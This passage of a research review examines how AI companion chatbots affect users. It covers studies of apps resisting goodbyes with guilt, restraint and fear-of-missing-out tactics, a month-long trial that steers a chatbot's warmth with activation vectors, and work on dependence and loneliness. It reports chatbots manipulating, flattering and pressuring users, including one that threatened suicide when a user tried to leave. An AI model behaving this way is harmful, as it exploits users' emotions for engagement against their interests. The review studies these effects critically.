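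Neither study followed the people who received such replies. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with chatbots when they were 18 to 25. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She said such agreement made her trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. Another said she turned to hers more because it reliably took her side against her boyfriend.

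### What the apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined the moment when a user tries to leave. It first measured how often users say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest chats. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that users who say goodbye voluntarily signal to the app that they are about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that signal.

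The team then tested six popular apps. No ordinary users took part, although the paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells". GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers' software sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

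| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect (the chatbot claims to be hurt) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
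| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% |

Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's main figure of 37.4% covers the first five apps, where 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Some summaries give a higher number, and the phrase "nearly half" appears in the paper's closing discussion, but the paper's counts don't support it.

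The category of manipulative replies is also broad. The most common tactic was the mildest, a remark like "You're leaving already?" that a polite host might make at the door. Even so, about one in eight manipulative replies used the language of physical restraint, after only four exchanges with a new user.

De Freitas and colleagues think that the business model explains the pattern, and Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. But a single wellness app is weak evidence, and the rates at which the other five resist goodbyes don't closely match how they make money. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika, which the researchers don't list among the apps with advertising, had more than twice that rate. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the clinginess may come from the characters.

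The audit also does not show that anyone designed these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. A developer could have asked for them in a hidden instruction, training on engagement could have favoured them, or a model could have picked them up from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay.

Evidence of commercial design is clearer elsewhere in the apps, because someone at the company has to design a button, while a language model can produce a pleading sentence that nobody there wrote. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined companion apps for dark patterns, design choices that push users towards what benefits the company. It counted 100 cases in how the apps presented choices, over half of them lopsided options such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. It found another 87 in how the apps presented information, including claims that a character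 had "infinite" memory.

### How much longer people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. The software then told participants to send one of three goodbyes. Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. The experiment did not include the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette reports that all six worked. After Jessie's reply, participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

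| Jessie's reply | Average time after goodbye | Average messages after goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The widely quoted "up to 14×" refers to messages in the fear-of-missing-out group. It matches the increase over the neutral farewell divided by the neutral farewell's figure, (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23, or about 14.7. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds and about three and a half messages, and the least effective added 26 seconds and less than one message.

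Some of that difference comes from the structure of the conversation. "Goodbye and take care" ends the exchange, but after "before you go, I want to say one more thing," the participant has to write back to hear the rest. This doesn't invalidate the result, because the tactic works the same way in a commercial app, but the first extra message is weak evidence of attachment to Jessie.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, the team compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The tactic worked again, and just as well after the shorter chat. This suggests that it doesn't depend on a growing bond, although ten more minutes is a small difference compared with the months that some people spend with a companion.

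### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry or guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had wanted to keep chatting for fun. The researchers then tested which of these feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of it in the fear-of-missing-out group. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, probably because they wrote a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the extra engagement.

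In the second experiment, people who got the fear-of-missing-out reply after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got the neutral reply. The two groups' enjoyment ratings were almost the same, at 57 and 58. The reply made people want the next message without making them expect to enjoy it more. The two feelings are still hard to separate in any one person, because people who reported more curiosity usually reported more enjoyment too.

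De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had answered the manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, and one person could fall into several of these categories. Everyone in the fear-of-missing-out group was curious, compared with 2% of those whom Jessie had told "I exist solely for you". More than half of that second group were polite. One participant reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough", and another, after a message in which Jessie grabbed them by the arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

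Outside the fear-of-missing-out group, much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of people saying goodbye a second time, a habit that serves them well with other people. This is still influence, since an app that counts messages would record each second goodbye as a success. But the experiments ended with the session, so they didn't test whether participants wanted to talk to Jessie the next day, or whether months of such replies would change their beliefs or lives. The results don't even show that the replies bring users back, which a steering effect depends on. The month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) treats a user's goodbye as one possible sign of attachment.

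### What the tactics cost the companies

Some of these replies may even drive people away. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The scores out of 100 were 46 for a neutral farewell, 74 for restraint, 70 for emotional neglect and 60 for pressure to respond. Restraint and neglect also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued.

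The fear-of-missing-out reply, by contrast, scored 43 for quitting, slightly below the neutral farewell, and did no measurable damage on any of the other ratings. A company that tested replies for engagement and complaints would therefore tend to keep this one and drop the pleading. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are bad at detecting this kind of manipulation and suggests that regulators might decide which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. His own data are a little more encouraging, because participants did rate the reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, though they didn't hold it against the company. A later abstract by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

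Someone who has confided in a companion for months has something to lose by quitting, unlike someone reading an imaginary exchange. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include several such users. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave Kindroid, another companion app, went back because he found its animated characters so lifelike. A third participant, who used ChatGPT as a partner, told it that he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it.

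In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion became possessive and told a woman what not to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than any plan to retain her. She left anyway and was too frightened to try another AI relationship.

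Chen and Hiniker argue that such behaviour benefits the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. Their study can't show how common the behaviour is, since they recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their companions online. But it suggests that guilt, which had no detectable effect after 15 minutes with Jessie, may matter more in a long relationship. One participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did.

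## A month of daily talks with warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

The experiments with Jessie lasted a single sitting. To find out whether weeks of warmth make people want a chatbot more, researchers have to bring the same people back day after day and randomly assign how warm each person's chatbot is. Hannah Rose Kirk and a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran such a trial between April and June 2025 and published it that December. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in all, and Kirk's trial is the most direct test of repetition among them.

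### A dial for warmth

Kirk's team made the chatbot warmer or colder with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activations. The simplest method, asking for warmth in the chatbot's hidden instructions, gives an experimenter only rough control, and a participant can undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

They chose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. Such a model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and revises that list in 80 successive layers. If *h* is the list at one layer, the researchers replaced it with

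*h* + *λv*

where *v* is the steering vector, a second list of the same length, and *λ* (lambda) sets its strength. Real lists have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If *h* is (2, 5, 1) and *v* is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), then *λ* = 1 gives (2.4, 4.8, 1.1) and *λ* = −0.5 gives (1.8, 5.1, 0.95). The later layers carry on from the altered numbers, and the reply comes out warmer or colder.

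"Warmer" here means more relationship-seeking. The chatbot invites a personal bond by simulating feelings, talking about itself and showing an investment in the user. If someone writes that a job interview went badly, a cold version might list common interview mistakes, while a warm one might reply that it had been hoping for good news and wants to hear everything.

To find *v*, the team had language models write conversations with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. This produced about 16,000 examples. A training program then adjusted *v*, leaving the model itself unchanged, to make this quantity as large as possible:

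[log P(warm reply with *v*) − log P(warm reply without *v*)] − [log P(cold reply with *v*) − log P(cold reply without *v*)]

P is the probability that the model would write that reply. Suppose adding *v* doubles the probability of the warm reply from 1% to 2% and halves that of the cold one from 1% to 0.5%. The brackets are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the total is about 1.39. In about half the steps, chosen at random, the program subtracted *v* and aimed for the opposite result, so that a single vector would work in both directions. The full formula also gives less weight to examples that the vector already handles well.

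The researchers trained 32 vectors for different layers and two sizes of model. They kept one at layer 31, which changed warmth a great deal without making the replies much less coherent. Another language model scored relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and each unit of *λ* raised the score by 2.4 points. Equivalent written instructions moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.8 points and GPT-4o's by 0.8.

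Simulated users then tried to change the chatbot's manner mid-conversation, for example by telling it to act more like a tool. Chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points, while strongly steered ones barely changed. The unsteered Llama (*λ* = 0) also changed its manner when told to. The main comparisons therefore exclude it and contrast the two warm versions (*λ* = 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (*λ* = −0.5 and −1).

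Raising *λ* made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. People with a warm chatbot probably got more agreement as well as more affection, and the trial can't separate the two. Because both count as emotional reinforcement, this is less of a problem for judging whether such replies change people than for a developer deciding which of them to reduce.

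### Twenty short conversations

The team recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race. Of the 2,028 who signed up for the month, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey five weeks later.

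The study randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and to one of two kinds of conversation. People either talked about their own lives (health, career, relationships) or debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of a proposal. For those whose chatbot had memory, GPT-4o summarised each chat and the software added the summary to the chatbot's instructions. This made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each.

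Participants in the month-long group talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. After each conversation they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it was, and on Fridays they answered questions about attachment. Over the month they talked to it for about 100 to 200 minutes in total, less than some users of companion apps spend in a day.

The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, so the high completion rate is not evidence of whether warm replies bring people back. That is the first link in a steering effect. The trial tests the second link, from repeated use to stronger attachment or belief. For the third link, changed choices, the reported results cover only what people said they would do and whether they stayed to say goodbye. The team also measured whether the chatbot could influence moral judgements and donations to charity,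 but kept those results for a separate paper.

### What the warm versions changed

Participants found the warm versions appealing at once, but the appeal declined over the month. People rated their feelings before and after each conversation, and on average the warm versions left them 2.9 points out of 100 more positive than the cold ones did. The warm versions' effect on mood shrank by 0.12 points per session, or more than two points over 20 sessions. The decline with the cold versions was too small to distinguish from zero.

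The sense of connection and of being understood also fell, by about 1.7 points a week overall and a further 0.5 for each unit of *λ*, or roughly 2.2 points a week for the warmest version and 1.2 for the coldest.

Kirk's team uses "separation distress" for the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended. The trial's most striking result is that this distress grew even as people enjoyed the chatbot less and felt less understood by it.

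The table shows the average difference between the warm and cold versions on several other outcomes.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 points |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Believing that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 points |
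| Social health after a month | +0.05 standard deviations (no clear difference) |
| Emotional health after a month | −0.02 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100, and a standard deviation measures how much people in the sample differ from one another. Even with the 14.5-point shift, participants on average saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. This view had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same, so repetition did little to strengthen it.

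Topic also had an effect. Reliance was 7.2 points higher after one week among participants who discussed their own lives than among those who debated policy, and 10.1 points higher after four weeks. Over the same period, the gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. One of the reliance questions was whether participants had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week. A policy debate offers less to act on, which explains part of the reliance gap but not why it widened.

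Memory had smaller effects. It moved people 3.0 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and 4.5 points towards feeling that AI seems conscious, but had no measurable effect on their wellbeing. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI list memory among the features they say foster dependency. The experiment only modestly supports that claim, though a chatbot has much less to remember after a month of ten-minute chats than after someone has confided in it for a year.

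### Beliefs about consciousness

The change in beliefs about consciousness is the trial's closest result to a steering effect on belief. Participants with warm versions became more inclined to think that AI systems in general, not just the chatbot they had talked to, are conscious, have emotions or feel pain, though most remained sceptical.

In the single-session group, the warm versions made no detectable difference to such beliefs (0.6 points). Kirk's team concludes that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole, but the timing of the questions could also explain the result. The month-long group answered them in their final session, just after talking to the chatbot, whereas the single-session group answered them five weeks after their only conversation. One warm chat might have shifted beliefs for a day or two and the effect faded before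 anyone measured it. To separate the effect of repetition from that of recency, the researchers would have needed to question the month-long group again some weeks after the trial ended. That would also have shown whether the change lasts, as a steering effect must.

The same problem applies to the wish for future companionship. A single warm session had no effect on that wish a month later, but nobody knows how strong it was in the month-long group a month after their last chat.

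### The goodbye test

People's ratings may reflect what they think an experimenter wants to hear, so the team added a test of behaviour. After everything else, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish the study immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money.

In the month-long group, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% of those who had one session. That is about 1.6 times the share and twice the odds (0.78 against 0.39). Both groups made the choice straight after a conversation, so this comparison avoids the recency problem. But the team did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. Although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, people who agree to and complete 20 conversations with a chatbot may be fonder of chatbots to begin with.

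The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall in how often people said goodbye to them. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm chatbot, but they were also frequent with the coldest one. The researchers suspect that some people wanted to see how such a businesslike system would handle a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

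Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness, as some did in the experiments with Jessie. But those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who did not (66 points versus 36), which suggests that the choice was related to attachment.

### No lasting gain in wellbeing

The team measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The warm versions made no clear difference to emotional or social health. This result is more informative than a null finding from a small trial because the margin of error for emotional health, −0.10 to +0.06 standard deviations, leaves room for only a small benefit or harm, at least at this dose and in the general population.

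People who had spent a month talking about their own problems ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy. The gap was 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Compared with people who had had only one session, the political group ended the month better off and the emotional group no worse off. Kirk's team interprets this to mean that the emotional conversations were not harmful in themselves, but that people could have used the time better. That interpretation depends on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned. It also isn't obvious why a ten-minute debate about policy would improve people's emotional health.

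### Why moderate warmth had the strongest pull

In the trial, appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship rose to a peak at moderate warmth and then dropped. Five warmth settings are too few to place the peak exactly, and it may lie somewhat above or below *λ* = 0.5. The belief that AI really is conscious rose steadily up to the warmest setting.

The trial doesn't show why people preferred moderation. The warmest chatbot wasn't noticeably less competent than the unsteered model, and most of its scores on standard tests were within 2–5% of that model's. One plausible explanation is that strong affection from a near-stranger feels unearned. Someone who has exchanged a few messages about a bad week may welcome sympathy but be put off by a program that says it treasures their friendship.

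People may respond less well to affection when they know it comes from a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers in text chats. In the emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when the AI was labelled as human. This is indirect support at best, since participants in Kirk's trial always knew they were talking to an AI and still responded to moderate warmth.

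For a company, the level of warmth at which appeal and attachment peak matters more than the reason they peak there. Both were highest at moderate warmth, so a developer who only wanted people to like the chatbot could settle on roughly the version that creates the most attachment, without measuring attachment or wanting it. That version would also look fairly restrained, so a test that searched only for extreme declarations of love would miss it.

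### Wanting more while liking less

The distinction between liking and wanting comes from research on drug addiction. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in their incentive-sensitisation theory that repeated use can strengthen the urge to take a drug without a matching increase in pleasure. A smoker may crave a cigarette but barely enjoy it. Kirk's team looked for a similar gap with chatbots. They measured liking by ratings of likeability and engagement, and wanting by separation distress.

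They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, and sorted everyone into four groups.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.4% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. If both trends had been pure noise, as likely to go up as down, about a quarter of participants would have landed in this group by chance, so the figure can't be used as the share of people who became dependent on a chatbot.

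The table's other figures give a better benchmark. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 29% of people (0.682 × 0.425) would have shown the dependency pattern. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting usually moved together.

Individual trends in wanting are especially noisy because each one rests on four weekly answers to one question. Separation distress also jumped in the final week, and a late jump can look like steady growth. If a participant's score is 40 for three weeks and 46 in the fourth, the best-fitting straight line rises by 1.8 points a week, even though nothing changed until the end. The question was about sadness that the week's conversations were finished, and on the last Friday there were no more to come. The jump may therefore reflect how people felt about losing the chatbot rather than an attachment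 that grew with each conversation.

Noise of this kind affects warm and cold versions alike, so the difference between them is more informative than the total. The odds of showing the dependency pattern were 1.32 times as high with the warm versions. Kirk's team converted this into a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people have to be exposed to something for one extra person to suffer harm. It takes four steps:

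1. About 21% of people with cold versions showed the pattern, so their odds were 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351 for the warm versions.
3. Odds of 0.351 correspond to a share of 0.351 / 1.351, or about 26%.
4. The difference is 5 percentage points, and 1 / 0.05 is 20.

For every 20 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would be expected to show the pattern. Having emotional conversations instead of political ones would be expected to add one person in 28. Combining a warm version with emotional conversations would be expected to add one in 12, compared with a cold version and political conversations.

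These estimates are imprecise. With about 800 people on each side of the comparison, the 5-point difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 11 or higher than 100. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance because they count only effects in the expected direction. The result for emotional conversations (*p* = 0.037) would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. A separate analysis of the gap between each person's two trends, which doesn't depend on sorting people into categories, found moderate and much clearer differences between companion-like conditions and the others.

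"Harm" is a strong word for the pattern too, because nobody showed that people in the dependency group were worse off, and the warm versions caused no measurable loss of wellbeing. The comparison is also with a deliberately cold chatbot, so some of the 5-point difference may come from people being glad to stop talking to the cold versions. An ordinary assistant falls between the warm and cold versions.

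People who started with worse social health found the chatbot slightly less engaging than others did but expressed a slightly stronger wish for AI companionship at the end, which fits the idea of wanting without liking. People who already used AI heavily scored 11 points higher on separation distress and 20 points higher on the wish for future companionship than people who rarely or never used it. However, these heavy users gave higher ratings whichever version they had. In 104 tests, the team found no group that was reliably more sensitive to the combination of a warm chatbot and emotional conversation. Past users may simply be people who like chatbots, so their higher scores don't show that earlier use had made them vulnerable.

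### Whether to call it addiction

The summary of Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, refers to "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The comparison has some merit, because declining enjoyment would normally make people lose interest, and in the trial it didn't. A month of use also increased people's demand for more without any lasting benefit.

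Psychiatrists already recognise that people can become addicted to activities such as gambling. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that heavy chatbot use can be understood in the same way. A chatbot is always available, replies at once and in personal terms, and offers validation without the friction of a human relationship. Treuer and Incze list five core features of behavioural addiction, and Kirk's trial has some bearing on each.

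| Feature | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| Salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts) | Only a question about wishing to talk between sessions |
| Tolerance (needing more for the same effect) | Enjoyment declined, but the team fixed the length of sessions |
| Impaired control | Impossible to observe, for the same reason |
| Withdrawal-like distress | Self-reported sadness when the conversations finished |
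| Functional impairment | No measurable loss of emotional or social health from warm versions |

The trial was badly suited to detecting addiction because participants could not use the chatbot too much, whereas the OpenAI–MIT trial let people chat for longer if they wished. Distress is the only feature of addiction it measured at all directly, and people could report distress without being addicted, just as they can feel sad when a good television series ends. Declining enjoyment is not enough to show tolerance either, since people also tire of things they could easily give up.

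Treuer and Incze's own patient, a 30-year-old software developer, more closely resembles the clinical picture. She began using a chatbot occasionally to talk about her marriage. Within several months she was using it for several hours a day, often late at night. She slept badly, withdrew from other people and spoke less to her husband. She later developed the delusion that he was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, sleep, psychotherapy and less use of the chatbot.

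Her use had clearly escalated, and her work and marriage had suffered. But the account does not describe her trying to cut down and failing, which would be the clearest sign of impaired control. She was also caring for a small child who was often ill and was under pressure to return to a demanding job. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that loneliness or early psychosis may lead people to chatbots, so heavy use can be a symptom rather than a cause. Since her treatment combined several measures, her recovery doesn't show which ones helped.

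The case against the label rests on stricter definitions. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none established either a true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Use is problematic only if a person loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite conflict and real harm, so turning to a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder.

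Attachment in the strict psychological sense also involves more than fondness. Dolan explains that a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Kirk's team measured distress at separation, and the question about wishing to discuss problems between sessions touches on turning to someone in distress. The team therefore uses "attachment" more loosely than the review defines it.

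The original records of the review's database search were lost, and it may not include every relevant study. Researchers have not yet demonstrated addiction in people who use a modern companion app for hours a day, but the review's twelve studies, some of them about robots, can't rule it out.

"Emotional dependence" is a closer description of what happened in Kirk's trial than "addiction", which fits poorly. Emotional dependence covers reliance that persists when it no longer helps, but most participants showed at most an early sign of it. Researchers could test for addiction more directly by letting people use a companion as much as they liked, then asking them to stop for a week and recording who could not. Clinicians don't have to settle the terminology first. Treuer and Incze suggest asking patients how long they spend with a chatbot, what it means to them, how well they sleep and which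 people it has replaced.

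## The OpenAI–MIT trial and other studies of loneliness and dependence

Before Kirk's trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in which participants could chat for longer than required, and OpenAI separately analysed how people were using ChatGPT. The two organisations introduced both studies in March 2025 in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. In each study, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. Several later studies have tried to determine whether heavy use caused that dependence.

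### Nine groups for 28 days

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial alongside the analysis of ordinary use. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each participant received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who completed the study earned $100.

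The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot and a kind of conversation. The chatbot used text, a professional and emotionally distant voice, or a more engaging voice. Some participants got personal prompts, such as a request to help them reflect on a treasured memory. Others got practical ones, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

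The team measured four outcomes by questionnaire.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week one |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | End of week one |

The team first measured dependence after a week of daily use, so the starting score already includes any change from the first few days.

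The revised report of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of voice, text or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. About 327 people were assigned to each form of the chatbot, so a comparison between two forms has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations either way, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. The trial can therefore rule out large differences but could easily have missed one of 0.1 standard deviations.

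Phang and colleagues report in their summary that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, once the analysis controlled for how long they had used the chatbot. The revised result is safer to rely on, because the assigned chatbot could affect how long people talked, which makes controlling for time risky. If the engaging voice leads people who would normally chat for five minutes to chat for ten, the ten-minute users of that voice are a different sort of person from the ten-minute users of text, and random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

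The engaging voice was also not especially warm. Software that searched the conversations for emotional cues found more in the engaging voice's replies than in the neutral voice's, but even more in the text replies. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about warmth than Kirk's.

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks and also socialised less. No group went without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

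### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it far more. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used.

Nobody assigned those extra minutes, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness. Suppose 100 people take part in such a trial and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. In the second week, ten of them go through a break-up. Each becomes one point lonelier on the four-point scale and starts chatting for half an hour a night. At the end, the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most are a point lonelier than everyone else. Adjusting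 for loneliness on the first day wouldn't remove this difference, because the ten were no lonelier than anyone else then.

Now suppose that nobody breaks up, but ten people enjoy the chatbot so much that they stop seeing friends in the evening and become a point lonelier as a result. The researchers would record the same minutes and the same scores. Both processes could also happen to the same person, with loneliness leading to more chatting and chatting leading to more loneliness.

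In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness* (Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues, 2026), 19 psychology students chose between talking to a chatbot and talking to a psychologist. Those who chose the chatbot averaged 6.69 on a loneliness scale, against 3.66 for the others. The sample is tiny, but a researcher who compared the two groups only afterwards could have mistaken this self-selection for an effect of the chatbot.

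The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users in the OpenAI–MIT trial was the engaging voice with no set topic, a hint that design may affect heavy use. If a more engaging chatbot leads people to talk for longer, that would support the first link in a steering effect. But a tenth of the 981 participants is only about 98 people spread over nine groups, so this pattern could easily be chance.

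### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users

OpenAI's other study used records of ordinary conversations. To avoid having staff read them, Phang and colleagues built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer one question about a conversation. Five test for the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of these detects its theme, the software runs related, narrower tests, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether ChatGPT has called the user "honey" or "sweetie".

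The team ran about 36 million such checks on more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers make mistakes, and a long conversation has more chances to be flagged. Still, the results broadly agreed with what users said about themselves. People who told OpenAI in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more flagged conversations.

The analysis focused on people who ranked among the top 1,000 users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Emotional cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

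These figures describe a minority within a group of unusually heavy users, so they don't give the share of all ChatGPT users who are emotionally involved with it. That share is probably small, but ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would be over 400,000 people.

The researchers also followed the heavy users for up to three months. The cues stayed level or declined for most people and increased only in a small group, whereas they should have generally become more frequent if repeated emotional conversations usually deepened attachment. The team knew too little about the small group to tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives caused the increase. The data also predate the sycophantic update of April 2025, and a person can become more attached without using more affectionate words.

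### What happened when people stopped

One way to test causation is to take the chatbot away from people chosen at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

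Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. Their general mood, overall well-being and working hours did not measurably change.

This is the best evidence so far that chatbot use can cause loneliness, although the effect is small and the evidence has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Also, 86% of the two-week group finished the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for dropouts, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about who left.

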